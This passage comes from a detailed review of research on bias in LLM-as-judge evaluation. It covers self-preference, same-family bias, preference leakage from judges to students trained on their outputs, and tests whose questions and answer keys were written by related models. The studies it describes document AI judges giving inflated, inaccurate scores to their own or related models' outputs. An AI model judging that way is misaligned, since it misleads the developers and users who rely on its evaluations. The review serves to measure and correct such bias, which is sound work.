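GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them much higher. This would be expected from a judge that scores every model strictly. Strictness doesn't affect ranks, because every judge assigns the same eight. Qwen's low win rate doesn't rule out inflation, because its answers were among the weakest and it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

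Leniency can also distort comparisons with a reference score. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference as a judge's score for its own responses minus a gold judgement of their quality. This controls for quality, but a judge that scores every model's responses too high would still get a positive self-preference score.

The rank comparison shows that a judge disagrees with the other judges about its own answers, but not which is right. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so they had no clinical verdict to settle the disagreement.

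In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show how far quality can distort estimates for individual families. They had judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) choose between answers from every pair of families, in both orders. No judge evaluated its own answers, so any effect had to come from the family. Each comparison shares out one point, so every judge awards half a point per answer on average, however lenient it is.

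The Yi judge gave Yi's answers an average of 0.497 points and other families' answers 0.501, so the naive comparison showed no family bias. But the other three judges gave Yi's answers an average of only 0.421, which makes the corrected bias 0.076. For Qwen, the naive comparison overstated the bias. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.160 more than other families' answers, but the other judges also gave Qwen's answers high scores, and the corrected bias was again 0.076. Across the four families, the naive measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality. The corrected bias was positive for every family and averaged 6.7 percentage points.

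Awuni and colleagues also tested whether the remaining effect was unmeasured quality. On 248 comparisons where two human annotators had agreed on a verdict, adding that verdict to a regression barely changed the same-family coefficient (0.370 before, 0.382 after). Adding a measure of how predictable each answer was to the judge reduced the coefficient by 61% in the full data. If judges favour relatives because their text is familiar, familiarity is part of how relatedness inflates the score. Controlling for it then removes some of the inflation, so the reduction doesn't make 61% of the effect legitimate.

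Whether 6.7 points matters depends on how close the competitors' scores are. Awuni and colleagues note that it exceeds eight of the nine gaps between adjacent entries in a top ten from AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that uses a model as judge, although the two scales differ. A bias of a few points would matter less for the extremes in *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a child-safety benchmark on which models' failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%. GPT-5.4 is one of the benchmark's three judges and also wrote some of the responses.

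### Checking who was right

When a program can check the answers to a task, researchers can separate justified self-preference from the harmful kind. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics problems, factual questions and coding tasks in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the researchers looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

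Most self-preference in the strongest judges was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was the correct one 97% of the time. The figure for the strongest Llama model was 95%. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately on all three kinds of task.

When its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own in 86% of mathematics comparisons. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 96 of 100 comparisons, and the judge chooses it every time. In the other four its answer is wrong, and it chooses it in three. Then 96 of its 99 votes for itself, or 97%, are justified, even though it chose three of its four wrong answers. Such a judge would distort scores most on the problems that are hardest for it.

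### When the evaluator is guessing

A judge that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time, even if it has no bias towards that answer. The 86% figure has no comparison to show how much of it comes from poor judgement.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took problems that the judge had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and asked it to judge again. They counted as self-preference only the extra votes the judge gave its own wrong answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%, a self-preference of 20 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers 30.6% and other models' wrong answers slightly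 more, so its self-preference was slightly below zero.

The researchers reran the experiments of four earlier papers in this way, with 37,448 queries. The baseline reduced measured self-preference by 89.6% on average, and 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. The average understates the bias that remains in some judges, because it counts reversals as reductions of more than 100%, such as 117% for Llama-3.2-3B in mathematics. On factual questions, seven of eleven judges still had a significant preference for their own mistakes, and Llama-3.3-70B's preference was 23 points. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models'.

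This test suits self-preference better than family bias. Roytburg and colleagues chose substitute answers that were equally right or wrong, but their rule doesn't exclude answers from other models in the judge's family. If the substitute came from one of those models and the judge also favours that model, subtracting it would remove some of the family bias along with the guesswork.

The baseline also weakens the evidence for one proposed remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues compared against the substitute answers and found mixed results with step-by-step reasoning, with some Qwen judges becoming more biased.

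### Labels from a related model

Model-written reference labels can hide inflation even in a crossed comparison. If a family A model labels all the transcripts in the two-by-two example, monitor A will tend to agree with those labels whichever family wrote the transcripts, so both of its scores rise. In the equation, this rise counts as monitor A's skill, and the relatedness effect stays at 0.04. Only labels from another source would reveal the problem. If each family labels its own transcripts instead, the bias raises the scores in the related cells and adds to the apparent inflation.

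This matters for studies that use models to decide which answers are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs of other models' answers.

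LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a self-preference of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a self-preference of −0.229. Eight judges had a significant positive bias, nine had a significant negative bias, and three had no significant bias. Self-preference is far from universal by this measure, whereas Ansari and colleagues found it in all eight of their judges.

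Part of the difference may come from the methods. Yang and colleagues' baseline averages over other models' answers, with each answer in a pair taking a turn as the target, so it can't exceed 0.5 and mostly reflects how often the judge makes the same choice in both orders. It doesn't remove, for example, a preference for long answers in a judge that also writes them. The researchers also didn't check whether other judges favored the same answers more or less than the two scoring models did. Most judges might favor LongCat's answers for reasons that the scores missed, and the reverse might be true of Claude's.

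The scores agree fairly well with human judgement. Three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen close cases. However, Gemini is related to two of the judges, the Gemma models, because Google makes all three. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, some of the Gemma answers in "equal" pairs are slightly worse than their partners. The measured biases for the Gemma models, +0.181 and +0.152, would then probably be too low.

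### A regression on human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people to measure quality and estimated self-bias and family bias together. Their regression is

judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error

Here α is a constant, and δ is the judge's leniency. β shows how strongly the judge's score follows the human score, and η allows for differences between aspects of quality, such as completeness and helpfulness. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the self-bias. "Family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it, so λ is the family bias. The human score replaces the generator effect.

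For example, suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives another model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.65. A judge with the same γ could still give itself and its competitors similar scores if its own answers were worse, because the bias would offset the lower quality.

The researchers collected 5,364 answers from nine models, and three trained annotators rated every answer on six aspects of quality. The same nine models acted as judges. The estimates differed in sign:

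| Judges | Self-bias (γ) | Family bias (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo | positive | positive |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | positive | positive |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 2 | almost none | positive |
| Llama 3 8B | negative | none |

The Mistral judges and the larger Llama 3 model showed no family bias either. Llama 3 8B's negative result came largely from scores for faithfulness, meaning whether an answer sticks to the material it was given. Human raters saw little difference between models on this, but the Llama judges gave low scores, especially to their own answers. The two older Claude models favoured answers from related models without noticeably favouring their own, so a test for self-preference alone would have missed their family bias.

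The biases were small in absolute terms. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare them to a difference of 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. But the top models' scores were so close that a difference of that size could change whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher.

Noise in the human ratings could produce some of this pattern. All the annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect). A noisy measure of quality makes β too small, and γ then absorbs part of the real difference between models. Strong models would then appear to overrate their own outputs and weak models to underrate theirs, which roughly matches the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B.

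To check this, the researchers replaced the human ratings with average ratings from models outside the family under study, and the estimates kept the same general pattern. Removing the weakest models' answers slightly reduced self-bias for every judge, but the estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant. The regression also assumes that judges reward other qualities, such as a particular style, as much as people do. If a judge scores a style higher than people do, and also writes in it, the regression will count the difference as self-bias.

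## Judges scoring models trained on related models' data

A judge may favour a model from another family if that model was trained on the judge's outputs. Developers often train a small model on a large model's answers, then grade it with the same large model or a close relative. Li and colleagues call the resulting bias preference leakage. It involves a generator that produces training data, a student trained on that data, and a judge that is related to the generator and scores the student.

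Li and colleagues found that three widely used benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, use a judge to score models trained on data from models related to that judge. All three use GPT-4 as the judge and rank models including Vicuna and Alpaca, which were trained on the outputs of GPT models.

### The experiment

To measure the bias, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. They then fine-tuned two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers separately, producing three versions of each student. They started from the pretrained models because the instruction-tuned ones might already have learned from other models' outputs.

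GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the versions of each student in pairs, using the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0. All versions of a student had the same starting weights and training prompts, and differed only in which model had written their training answers.

### The preference leakage score

For each student, the score compares the win rate from the related judge with the win rate from the judge related to its opponent:

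(related judge's win rate − average of the two win rates) / average of the two win rates

The preference leakage score is the mean of this figure for the two students. Suppose one student wins 60% of comparisons under its related judge and 40% under the other judge. Its average win rate is 50%, so the figure is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. If the judges can't declare ties, its opponent also wins 60% under its own related judge and 40% under the other, so the score for the pair is 20%.

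The score is relative, not a difference in percentage points. Win rates of 30% and 20% also give a student a score of 20%, though the judges are 10 points apart instead of 20. Because both judges see the same answers, a difference in quality between the students can't produce a positive score by itself.

The relative scale makes the two benchmarks hard to compare. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has no ties, the Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's answers beat the one trained on Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 36.8% when Gemini judged, for a score of 18.4%. The same pair scored 28.7% on Arena-Hard, where both judges declared ties in more than a third of comparisons, which lowered the win rates and so raised the score. Li and colleagues suggest a different reason for Arena-Hard's higher scores, that its questions are harder or of different types. In percentage points, the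 judges were about 18 apart on both benchmarks for this pair. The Qwen students still show a real difference, with gaps of about 26 points on Arena-Hard and 18.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### Which judges favoured their students

The size of the effect depended heavily on the models involved. Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth generator and judge. These are the scores averaged over the two benchmarks:

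| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The score for a pair of judges doesn't show which one is biased. Li and colleagues therefore had three annotators compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and took the majority verdict. Most of the bias in this sample came from the Gemini judge, which gave its own student 13 points more than the annotators did against GPT-4o's student and 19 points more against Llama's. GPT-4o gave its own student 5 to 6 points more than the annotators did in both pairings, which could be due to chance with so few questions. The Llama judge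 gave its own student 3 points more than the annotators did against Gemini's student and 10 points less against GPT-4o's.

The human verdicts also help explain the near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama. People preferred the GPT-4o student to the Llama student in 62% of comparisons. The GPT-4o judge did so in 68%, and the Llama judge in 72%. Both judges gave the GPT-4o student more wins than people did, but the score is close to zero because it measures only how far the two judges disagree.

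Another explanation, which Li and colleagues gave in the first version of their paper, is that GPT-4 already favours Llama models and Llama's students inherit the advantage. The annotations partly support this. Against Gemini's student, Llama's student got 10 points more from GPT-4o than from people, but against GPT-4o's own student it got 6 points less.

### How the score changes with relatedness

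Li and colleagues next varied the relationship between judge and generator. They tested only the Mistral students trained on GPT-4o and Gemini data, the pair with the highest score among the original Mistral comparisons.

| Link between judge and generator | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
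| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the two inheritance conditions, a Mistral student that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote new answers, and the researchers trained a fresh Mistral model on them. The new model's training data contained no text from GPT-4o or Gemini, yet the score hardly fell. This part of the comparison is cleaner because the judges were the same as in the first row.

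For the family conditions, the researchers kept the original students and replaced the judges. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were from the same series as the generators, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were from different series. These judges differ in quality as well as in relatedness. A weak judge that often guesses moves all win rates towards 50%, which lowers the score whether or not the judge is related to the generator. If a judge pair that gave win rates of 60% and 40% instead decided half of its comparisons at random, the rates would become 55% and 45%, and the score would fall from 20% to 10%. This could partly explain the low score for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

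The wording of the judges' instructions also affects the scores. When Li and colleagues rewrote the prompts, the first row's Arena-Hard score rose from 28.7% to 38.7%, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 18.4% to 16.5%. The Arena-Hard change is larger than the 6-point difference between the two family conditions. The experiment gives good reason to think that a judge's direct involvement in the training data matters more than a shared model family, but it can't reliably establish the size of the effect for each degree of relatedness.

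### Training method, data and type of question

The score depends heavily on how the student learns from the generator. It averaged 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning, in which the student imitates the generator's answers. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), it was 5.2%. For DPO, the researchers first fine-tuned the student on answers written by people. The generator then only chose the better of two answers, and the student learned from its choices. When the researchers put four of the generator's answers in the student's prompt as examples, without any training, the score was −2.7%.

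DPO produced little leakage even though it trains the student directly on the future judge's preferences. This may be because the bias depends mainly on how the student writes, and a student picks up less of a generator's writing style from its choices than from its text. Labels can still pass on some preferences. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers gave teacher models different value preferences and had them label data for unrelated tasks. Students fine-tuned only on the labelled data shifted towards their own teacher's values in every combination of teacher, dataset and student. The researchers did not test whether a judge would score those students higher.

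Developers usually mix data from several sources, so Li and colleagues also replaced part of the generator's text with answers written by people or by various other models. They kept the total at 30,000 examples and tested generator shares of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The score rose with the generator's share, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by mixing in other data, but they can't assume that a small share of the generator's text is harmless.

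Smaller students generally had higher scores. Among Llama 3 students, the average fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. Among Qwen2.5 students, it was highest at 3 billion parameters (35.4%) and was 27.9% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly the features that recur throughout the training text, such as its format. Ordinary contamination, by contrast, tends to affect large models more because they memorise more.

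The score was lowest for mathematics questions (7.7%) and highest for programming questions (31.4%). Scores for business, daily life, science and writing were between 16% and 21%. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to subjectivity, because a judge's preferences can affect its verdict more when a question has no single right answer. Mathematics fits this explanation. Programming fits less well because running code shows whether it works, although the judges had to assess it by reading, and two correct programs can differ greatly in style and explanation. Li and colleagues also sorted the judges' stated reasons into categories such as completeness and fairness. The scores for these categories were all between 27.9% and 32.4%, too narrow a range to support much of a conclusion about subjectivity.

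The effect on leaderboards is harder to measure. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge, with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. The three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 Preview ranked one place higher. Four models are too few to separate preference leakage from other differences between the two leaderboards.

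### What the judges respond to

A judge's bias towards its students, the models trained on its data, doesn't seem to require deliberate recognition. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether an answer came from one of its students. Accuracy was between 41% and 53%, where guessing would give 50%. When the judges had to pick their student's answer out of two, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%. Gemini showed the strongest bias in the human comparison even though it couldn't identify its students.

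The students' answers do contain clear traces of their origin. BERT, a small and much older language model, was fine-tuned to tell which of the three generators had trained the student that wrote an answer, and it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. BERT learned from labelled examples, which the judges did not have, but a judge could still respond to the same traces without being able to say what they are.

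Li and colleagues found that the effect shrank when they removed the generator's style or format from the text, which supports this account. Awuni and colleagues linked much of the family bias they measured to familiarity. On average, their judges gave tokens in a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave tokens in an unrelated model's answer. But a general measure of how similar the answers were in meaning and style did not predict which ones the judges favoured. The judges may be responding to finer details, such as lists or habits of phrasing, which that measure doesn't capture well.

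### Reducing the bias

Li and colleagues tested remedies on existing human-labelled comparisons, each between an answer from GPT-4 and one from a related model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured error bias, which is the rate at which the judge wrongly chose GPT-4's answer minus the rate at which it wrongly chose the related model's. Suppose the judge wrongly chose GPT-4's answer in 30 of 100 cases where people preferred the related model's, and wrongly chose the related model's in 12 of 100 cases where people preferred GPT-4's. The error bias is then 30% − 12%, or 18 percentage points. A judge that errs at the same rate in both directions has an error bias of zero, even if it makes many mistakes.

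The researchers tried five methods:

- a warning in the instructions against self-preference
- step-by-step reasoning before the verdict
- paraphrasing the text before the judge sees it
- a single correction for the judge's average bias, estimated from separate comparisons
- contextual calibration, in which the correction depends on comparisons similar to the one at hand

Contextual calibration worked best, reducing error bias by more than half, from 17.8 to 7.3. To estimate the correction, a tester needs a separate set of comparisons and must know which model wrote each answer. Unlike in the main experiment, both answers in every pair were related to GPT-4, so the test provides little evidence about how well calibration would work between a related student and an unrelated one.

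### Judges that share a model's mistakes

A judge can favour a model it had no part in training. Goel and colleagues tested whether judges give higher marks to models that are functionally similar to them. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard problems in 14 subjects, in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge, using CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond what accuracy would explain. Nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

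Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice form, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across all models, the correlation between similarity to the judge and the marks received averaged 0.84. Much of this reflects ability, since the more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for all nine judges. The effect of similarity tended to be larger for the smaller judges.

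The likely cause differs from the one in Li and colleagues' experiment. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so if it has learned the same error as the model it is scoring, it will mark the wrong answer as right. A reliable answer key would help, but rewriting the answer in a neutral style wouldn't. The control for accuracy is imperfect because some models may do better at free-text answers than their multiple-choice results suggest, which could explain part of the remaining correlation.

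Excluding the model under test from judging is therefore not enough. Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike.

### Judges of image captions

Judges show similar preferences when they score image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had each of twelve multimodal models, which take images as well as text, write one caption for each of 4,500 images. Every model then scored every caption twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, for about 1.3 million scores.

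To separate preference from quality, the researchers rescaled each evaluator's average scores to the same mean and spread, which removes differences in leniency. They then did the same for the scores that each caption writer received. After this rescaling, a model's "philautia score" is the number of standard deviations by which it rates its own captions above the average rating from all twelve evaluators. All twelve models had a positive score in both settings. With references, InternVL2.5-8B scored highest at 3.02 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.64, while GPT-4o scored only 0.55.

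These scores measure how unusual a model's rating of itself is, not how many extra points it gives itself. If the other eleven evaluators agree closely about a model's captions, even a small difference in its own rating produces a high score. With twelve evaluators, the score can't exceed about 3.3, so InternVL's is close to the maximum. A single outlier can also distort the score. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest score, 0.49, but it rose to 0.93 when the researchers left out LLaVA-1.5, which had rated Qwen's captions exceptionally low.

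Judges also tended to favour related models. Of the 12 ratings that the four models built on Qwen language models gave one another, 9 were above average. Only one other possible set of four models, or a few tied sets, had more above-average ratings. When judging without references, LLaVA-1.5 favoured its two successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, by 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations. LLaVA-NeXT reuses a trained component and training data from LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on captions written by a LLaVA-NeXT model. The study can't determine which of these links matters.

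GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, even though they come from different developers. Koyama and colleagues mention shared training data as one possible reason but can't confirm it. A rule that only forbids judges from the same family would have allowed this pairing.

To reduce this bias, the researchers combined five evaluators into one, weighting them using human judgements. The combined evaluator had a philautia score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone in the same setting. It agreed with people slightly better than GPT-4o did on one benchmark (56.4 compared with 56.1 on a rank correlation scaled to 100) and somewhat worse on another (59.0 compared with 61.5). The reduction in bias is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the combination whose score was closest to zero on the same data. Running five models also costs more than running one.

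### Small and undetectable effects

Some crossed comparisons find much weaker same-family preferences. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues analysed 7,489 individual verdicts from their child-safety benchmark, controlling for each judge's strictness and each model's quality. Judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family, but this barely affected the comparison between models. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than other judges did. This figure includes judges' rankings of their own answers, for which the preference was about as large, so the study can't show that judges also favour related models.

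A judge may also seem to favour related models when it actually favours something that all models have in common. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, corrects for this by subtracting the preferences of six control judges. If a judge chooses a related model's answers 10 points more often than people do, and the control judges choose them 6 points more often, only the remaining 4 points count. Most related pairs still had a positive score after this correction. By contrast, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), using data on how models choose between human-written and model-written text, found that models shared a strong preference for model-written text but had no detectable extra preference for text from the same model.

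*Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction* (Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland, 2026) tests whether the advantage a judge gives its own model family is larger than the inconsistency in the judge's own scores. Five models extracted explanations from a published medical review. Each explanation stated the context in which a measure works, the mechanism and the outcome. One verifier from each model's family then scored all the extractions for integrity on a scale from 0 to 3. Before any correction, four of the five verifiers gave significantly higher scores to their own family's extractions.

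The researchers then adjusted for strictness, which differed by up to 0.43 points between verifiers. They also had the verifiers rescore some extractions to measure how much their scores drifted. For Gemini, Grok and Qwen, the remaining same-family advantage was clearly smaller than this drift. For Claude and Codex, the comparison was inconclusive.

A consistent preference smaller than the drift could still change the order of two models with close average scores, because random drift largely averages out over many items and the preference does not. The study also covers only one review and one model per family. Its verifiers had cues to which model had written each extraction, so the result may not apply to judges that see only the text.

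## Test questions and scenarios written by a related model

A test written by a related model can inflate a model's score even when the grading is fair. A model tends to write questions on subjects covered in its training data, and related models were probably trained on much of the same material. They may also find its phrasing easier to interpret. If the model writes the answer key too, the key will contain its mistakes, and related models that make the same mistakes will be marked correct.

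### Wrong answers in the key

Suppose a family A model writes 100 questions and an answer key, and 10 of the answers in the key are wrong. Another family A model and a family B model then take the test:

| | Family A model | Family B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 90 questions with a correct key | 72 | 72 |
| Answers that match the key on the other 10 | 7 | 1 |
| **Reported score** | **79** | **73** |
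| Correct answers on the other 10 | 2 | 7 |
| **True score** | **74** | **79** |

The family B model is five points better, but the test puts it six points behind.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, prove that models on average agree more with their own keys than with keys from a randomly chosen model. They treat writing the key and taking the test as two independent draws from a model's probabilities for the possible answers. If p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the probabilities that two models give answer y, the chance that one model's answer matches the other's key is Σ p₁(y)p₂(y). This can be rewritten as

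agreement = average of the two models' agreement with themselves − ½ Σ (p₁(y) − p₂(y))²

For example, one model chooses between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another with 0.6 and 0.4. The first matches its own key 82% of the time and the second 52%, an average of 67%. They match each other's keys 58% of the time, 9 percentage points below that average. This gap equals half the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities. Closely related models have similar probabilities, so the gap is small and a related model gets nearly the same advantage as the model that wrote the key.

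The advantage holds only on average. In the example, the second model matches the first model's key more often than its own key because its answers are less consistent. The proof is also about whether answers agree, not whether they are right.

### Translation tests

Xu and colleagues measured how far a test favours the model that wrote it when there is no answer key. In their translation experiment, Gemini, GPT and Claude models wrote the texts, translated them into English and graded the translations. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. The researchers isolated the effect of writing the texts by grading the translations with MetricX-QE, a translation metric that isn't built on any of the three models. They also had the models grade translations of human-written texts, to isolate the effect of grading.

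They then compared a model's average rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests. These are the places that each model gained on its own test:

| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Graded translations of human-written texts | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Wrote the texts and graded the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

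Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing the test and from grading it compound. Doing both jobs produced significantly more bias than writing alone for all three models, but more than grading alone only for Claude. The texts differed between the grading-only and both-jobs conditions, so that comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that writing the test generally adds to a grader's bias.

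The combined bias was large enough to change the ranking. Each of the three models came first on the test it wrote and graded, and Claude came last on the other two tests.

These figures probably exaggerate the bias, because the tests used for comparison are biased too. Suppose three models translate equally well, and each test moves the model that wrote it up by 0.2 places and the other two down by 0.1 each. Every model then ranks 0.3 places higher on its own test than on the others, although its own test raised it by only 0.2.

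The study also evaluates one model on a test written by a related model. On Bemba, the three tests ranked Google's Gemma 3 against a Mistral model and a Qwen model. Gemma's average rank was 1.125 on the test written by Gemini, also a Google model, and 1.135 across the other two tests. Gemma therefore had no visible advantage on Gemini's test, though it came first so often that there was little room for one.

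### Varied source texts

Xu and colleagues attribute much of the bias to the models' weak command of the languages, which makes each model fall back on its own patterns. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating a phrase, compared with 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's. Gemini translated its own repetitive texts slightly better than the other models did. In Aymara, the repetition survived in 90% of Gemini's translations and 94% of the other models'.

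When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, none gained more than about 0.15 places. The pattern was less consistent for general chatbot questions. Gemini gained 0.02 places with English questions and 0.39 with Bemba questions. Claude's gain rose from about zero to 0.18, but GPT's was about 0.2 in both languages.

The researchers also tested whether more varied texts would reduce the bias. From each model's 200 texts in Bemba and in Aymara, they picked the 50 that least resembled its other texts, the 50 that most resembled them, and a random 50. The places gained were:

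| Model and role | Least varied | Random | Most varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, writing only | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GPT, writing only | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Claude, writing only | 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Gemini, writing and grading | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| GPT, writing and grading | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Claude, writing and grading | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The most varied texts produced significantly less bias than the least varied ones, except when GPT both wrote and graded. But the improvement is at most 0.1 places over the random set, which resembles what a developer would use without filtering. Choosing varied texts also requires generating four times as many as the test needs, and most of the bias remains when the same model writes and grades.

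### Mathematics and knowledge questions

Yuan and colleagues studied tests with fixed answers, which need no judge. Seven models each wrote questions and answer keys for the subjects of two human-made benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Because the new tests differed in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same test. They defined self-bias as this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on the human-made benchmark.

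Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%. On the human-made test, the model scores 50% and the reference models also average 50%. The ratio of the model's score to the reference average is 1.10 on its own test and 1.00 on the human-made test, so the self-bias is 0.10.

Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 on the MMLU-Pro subjects, expressed as a fraction of the reference models' average accuracy. If that average is 60%, a bias of 0.103 equals about six percentage points.

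Some models had a negative bias on model-written tests in general. For example, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distillation of R1 into Qwen did relatively worse on them than on the human-made tests in both subjects. Yuan and colleagues think that such models had seen the human-made questions in training. A contamination test supported this in mathematics for the DeepSeek model and QwQ-32B, and on MMLU-Pro for those two plus GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the contamination test also compares results on human-made and synthetic questions, so it isn't entirely independent evidence.

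If the explanation is right, the human-made tests are a poor baseline. A model that has seen the questions gets too high a ratio on them, which lowers its measured self-bias. The inflated ratio also raises the reference average, which makes the other models' self-bias look larger. Comparing each model's ratio on its own test with its ratio on the other models' tests would avoid the human-made baseline.

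The researchers next looked for the source of the bias by changing one part of the test at a time:

| Source of bias | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human-written questions with the model's answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | Human-written questions, reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

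The answer key had the largest effect in both subjects. In mathematics, the separate effects add up to 0.137, more than the overall bias of 0.103, so they can't be read as shares of it. The estimated effect of question choice also depends on o3-mini, which was used in place of human annotators. It is an OpenAI model, as are two of the seven question writers, so it may share some of their mistakes.

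### Combining several question writers

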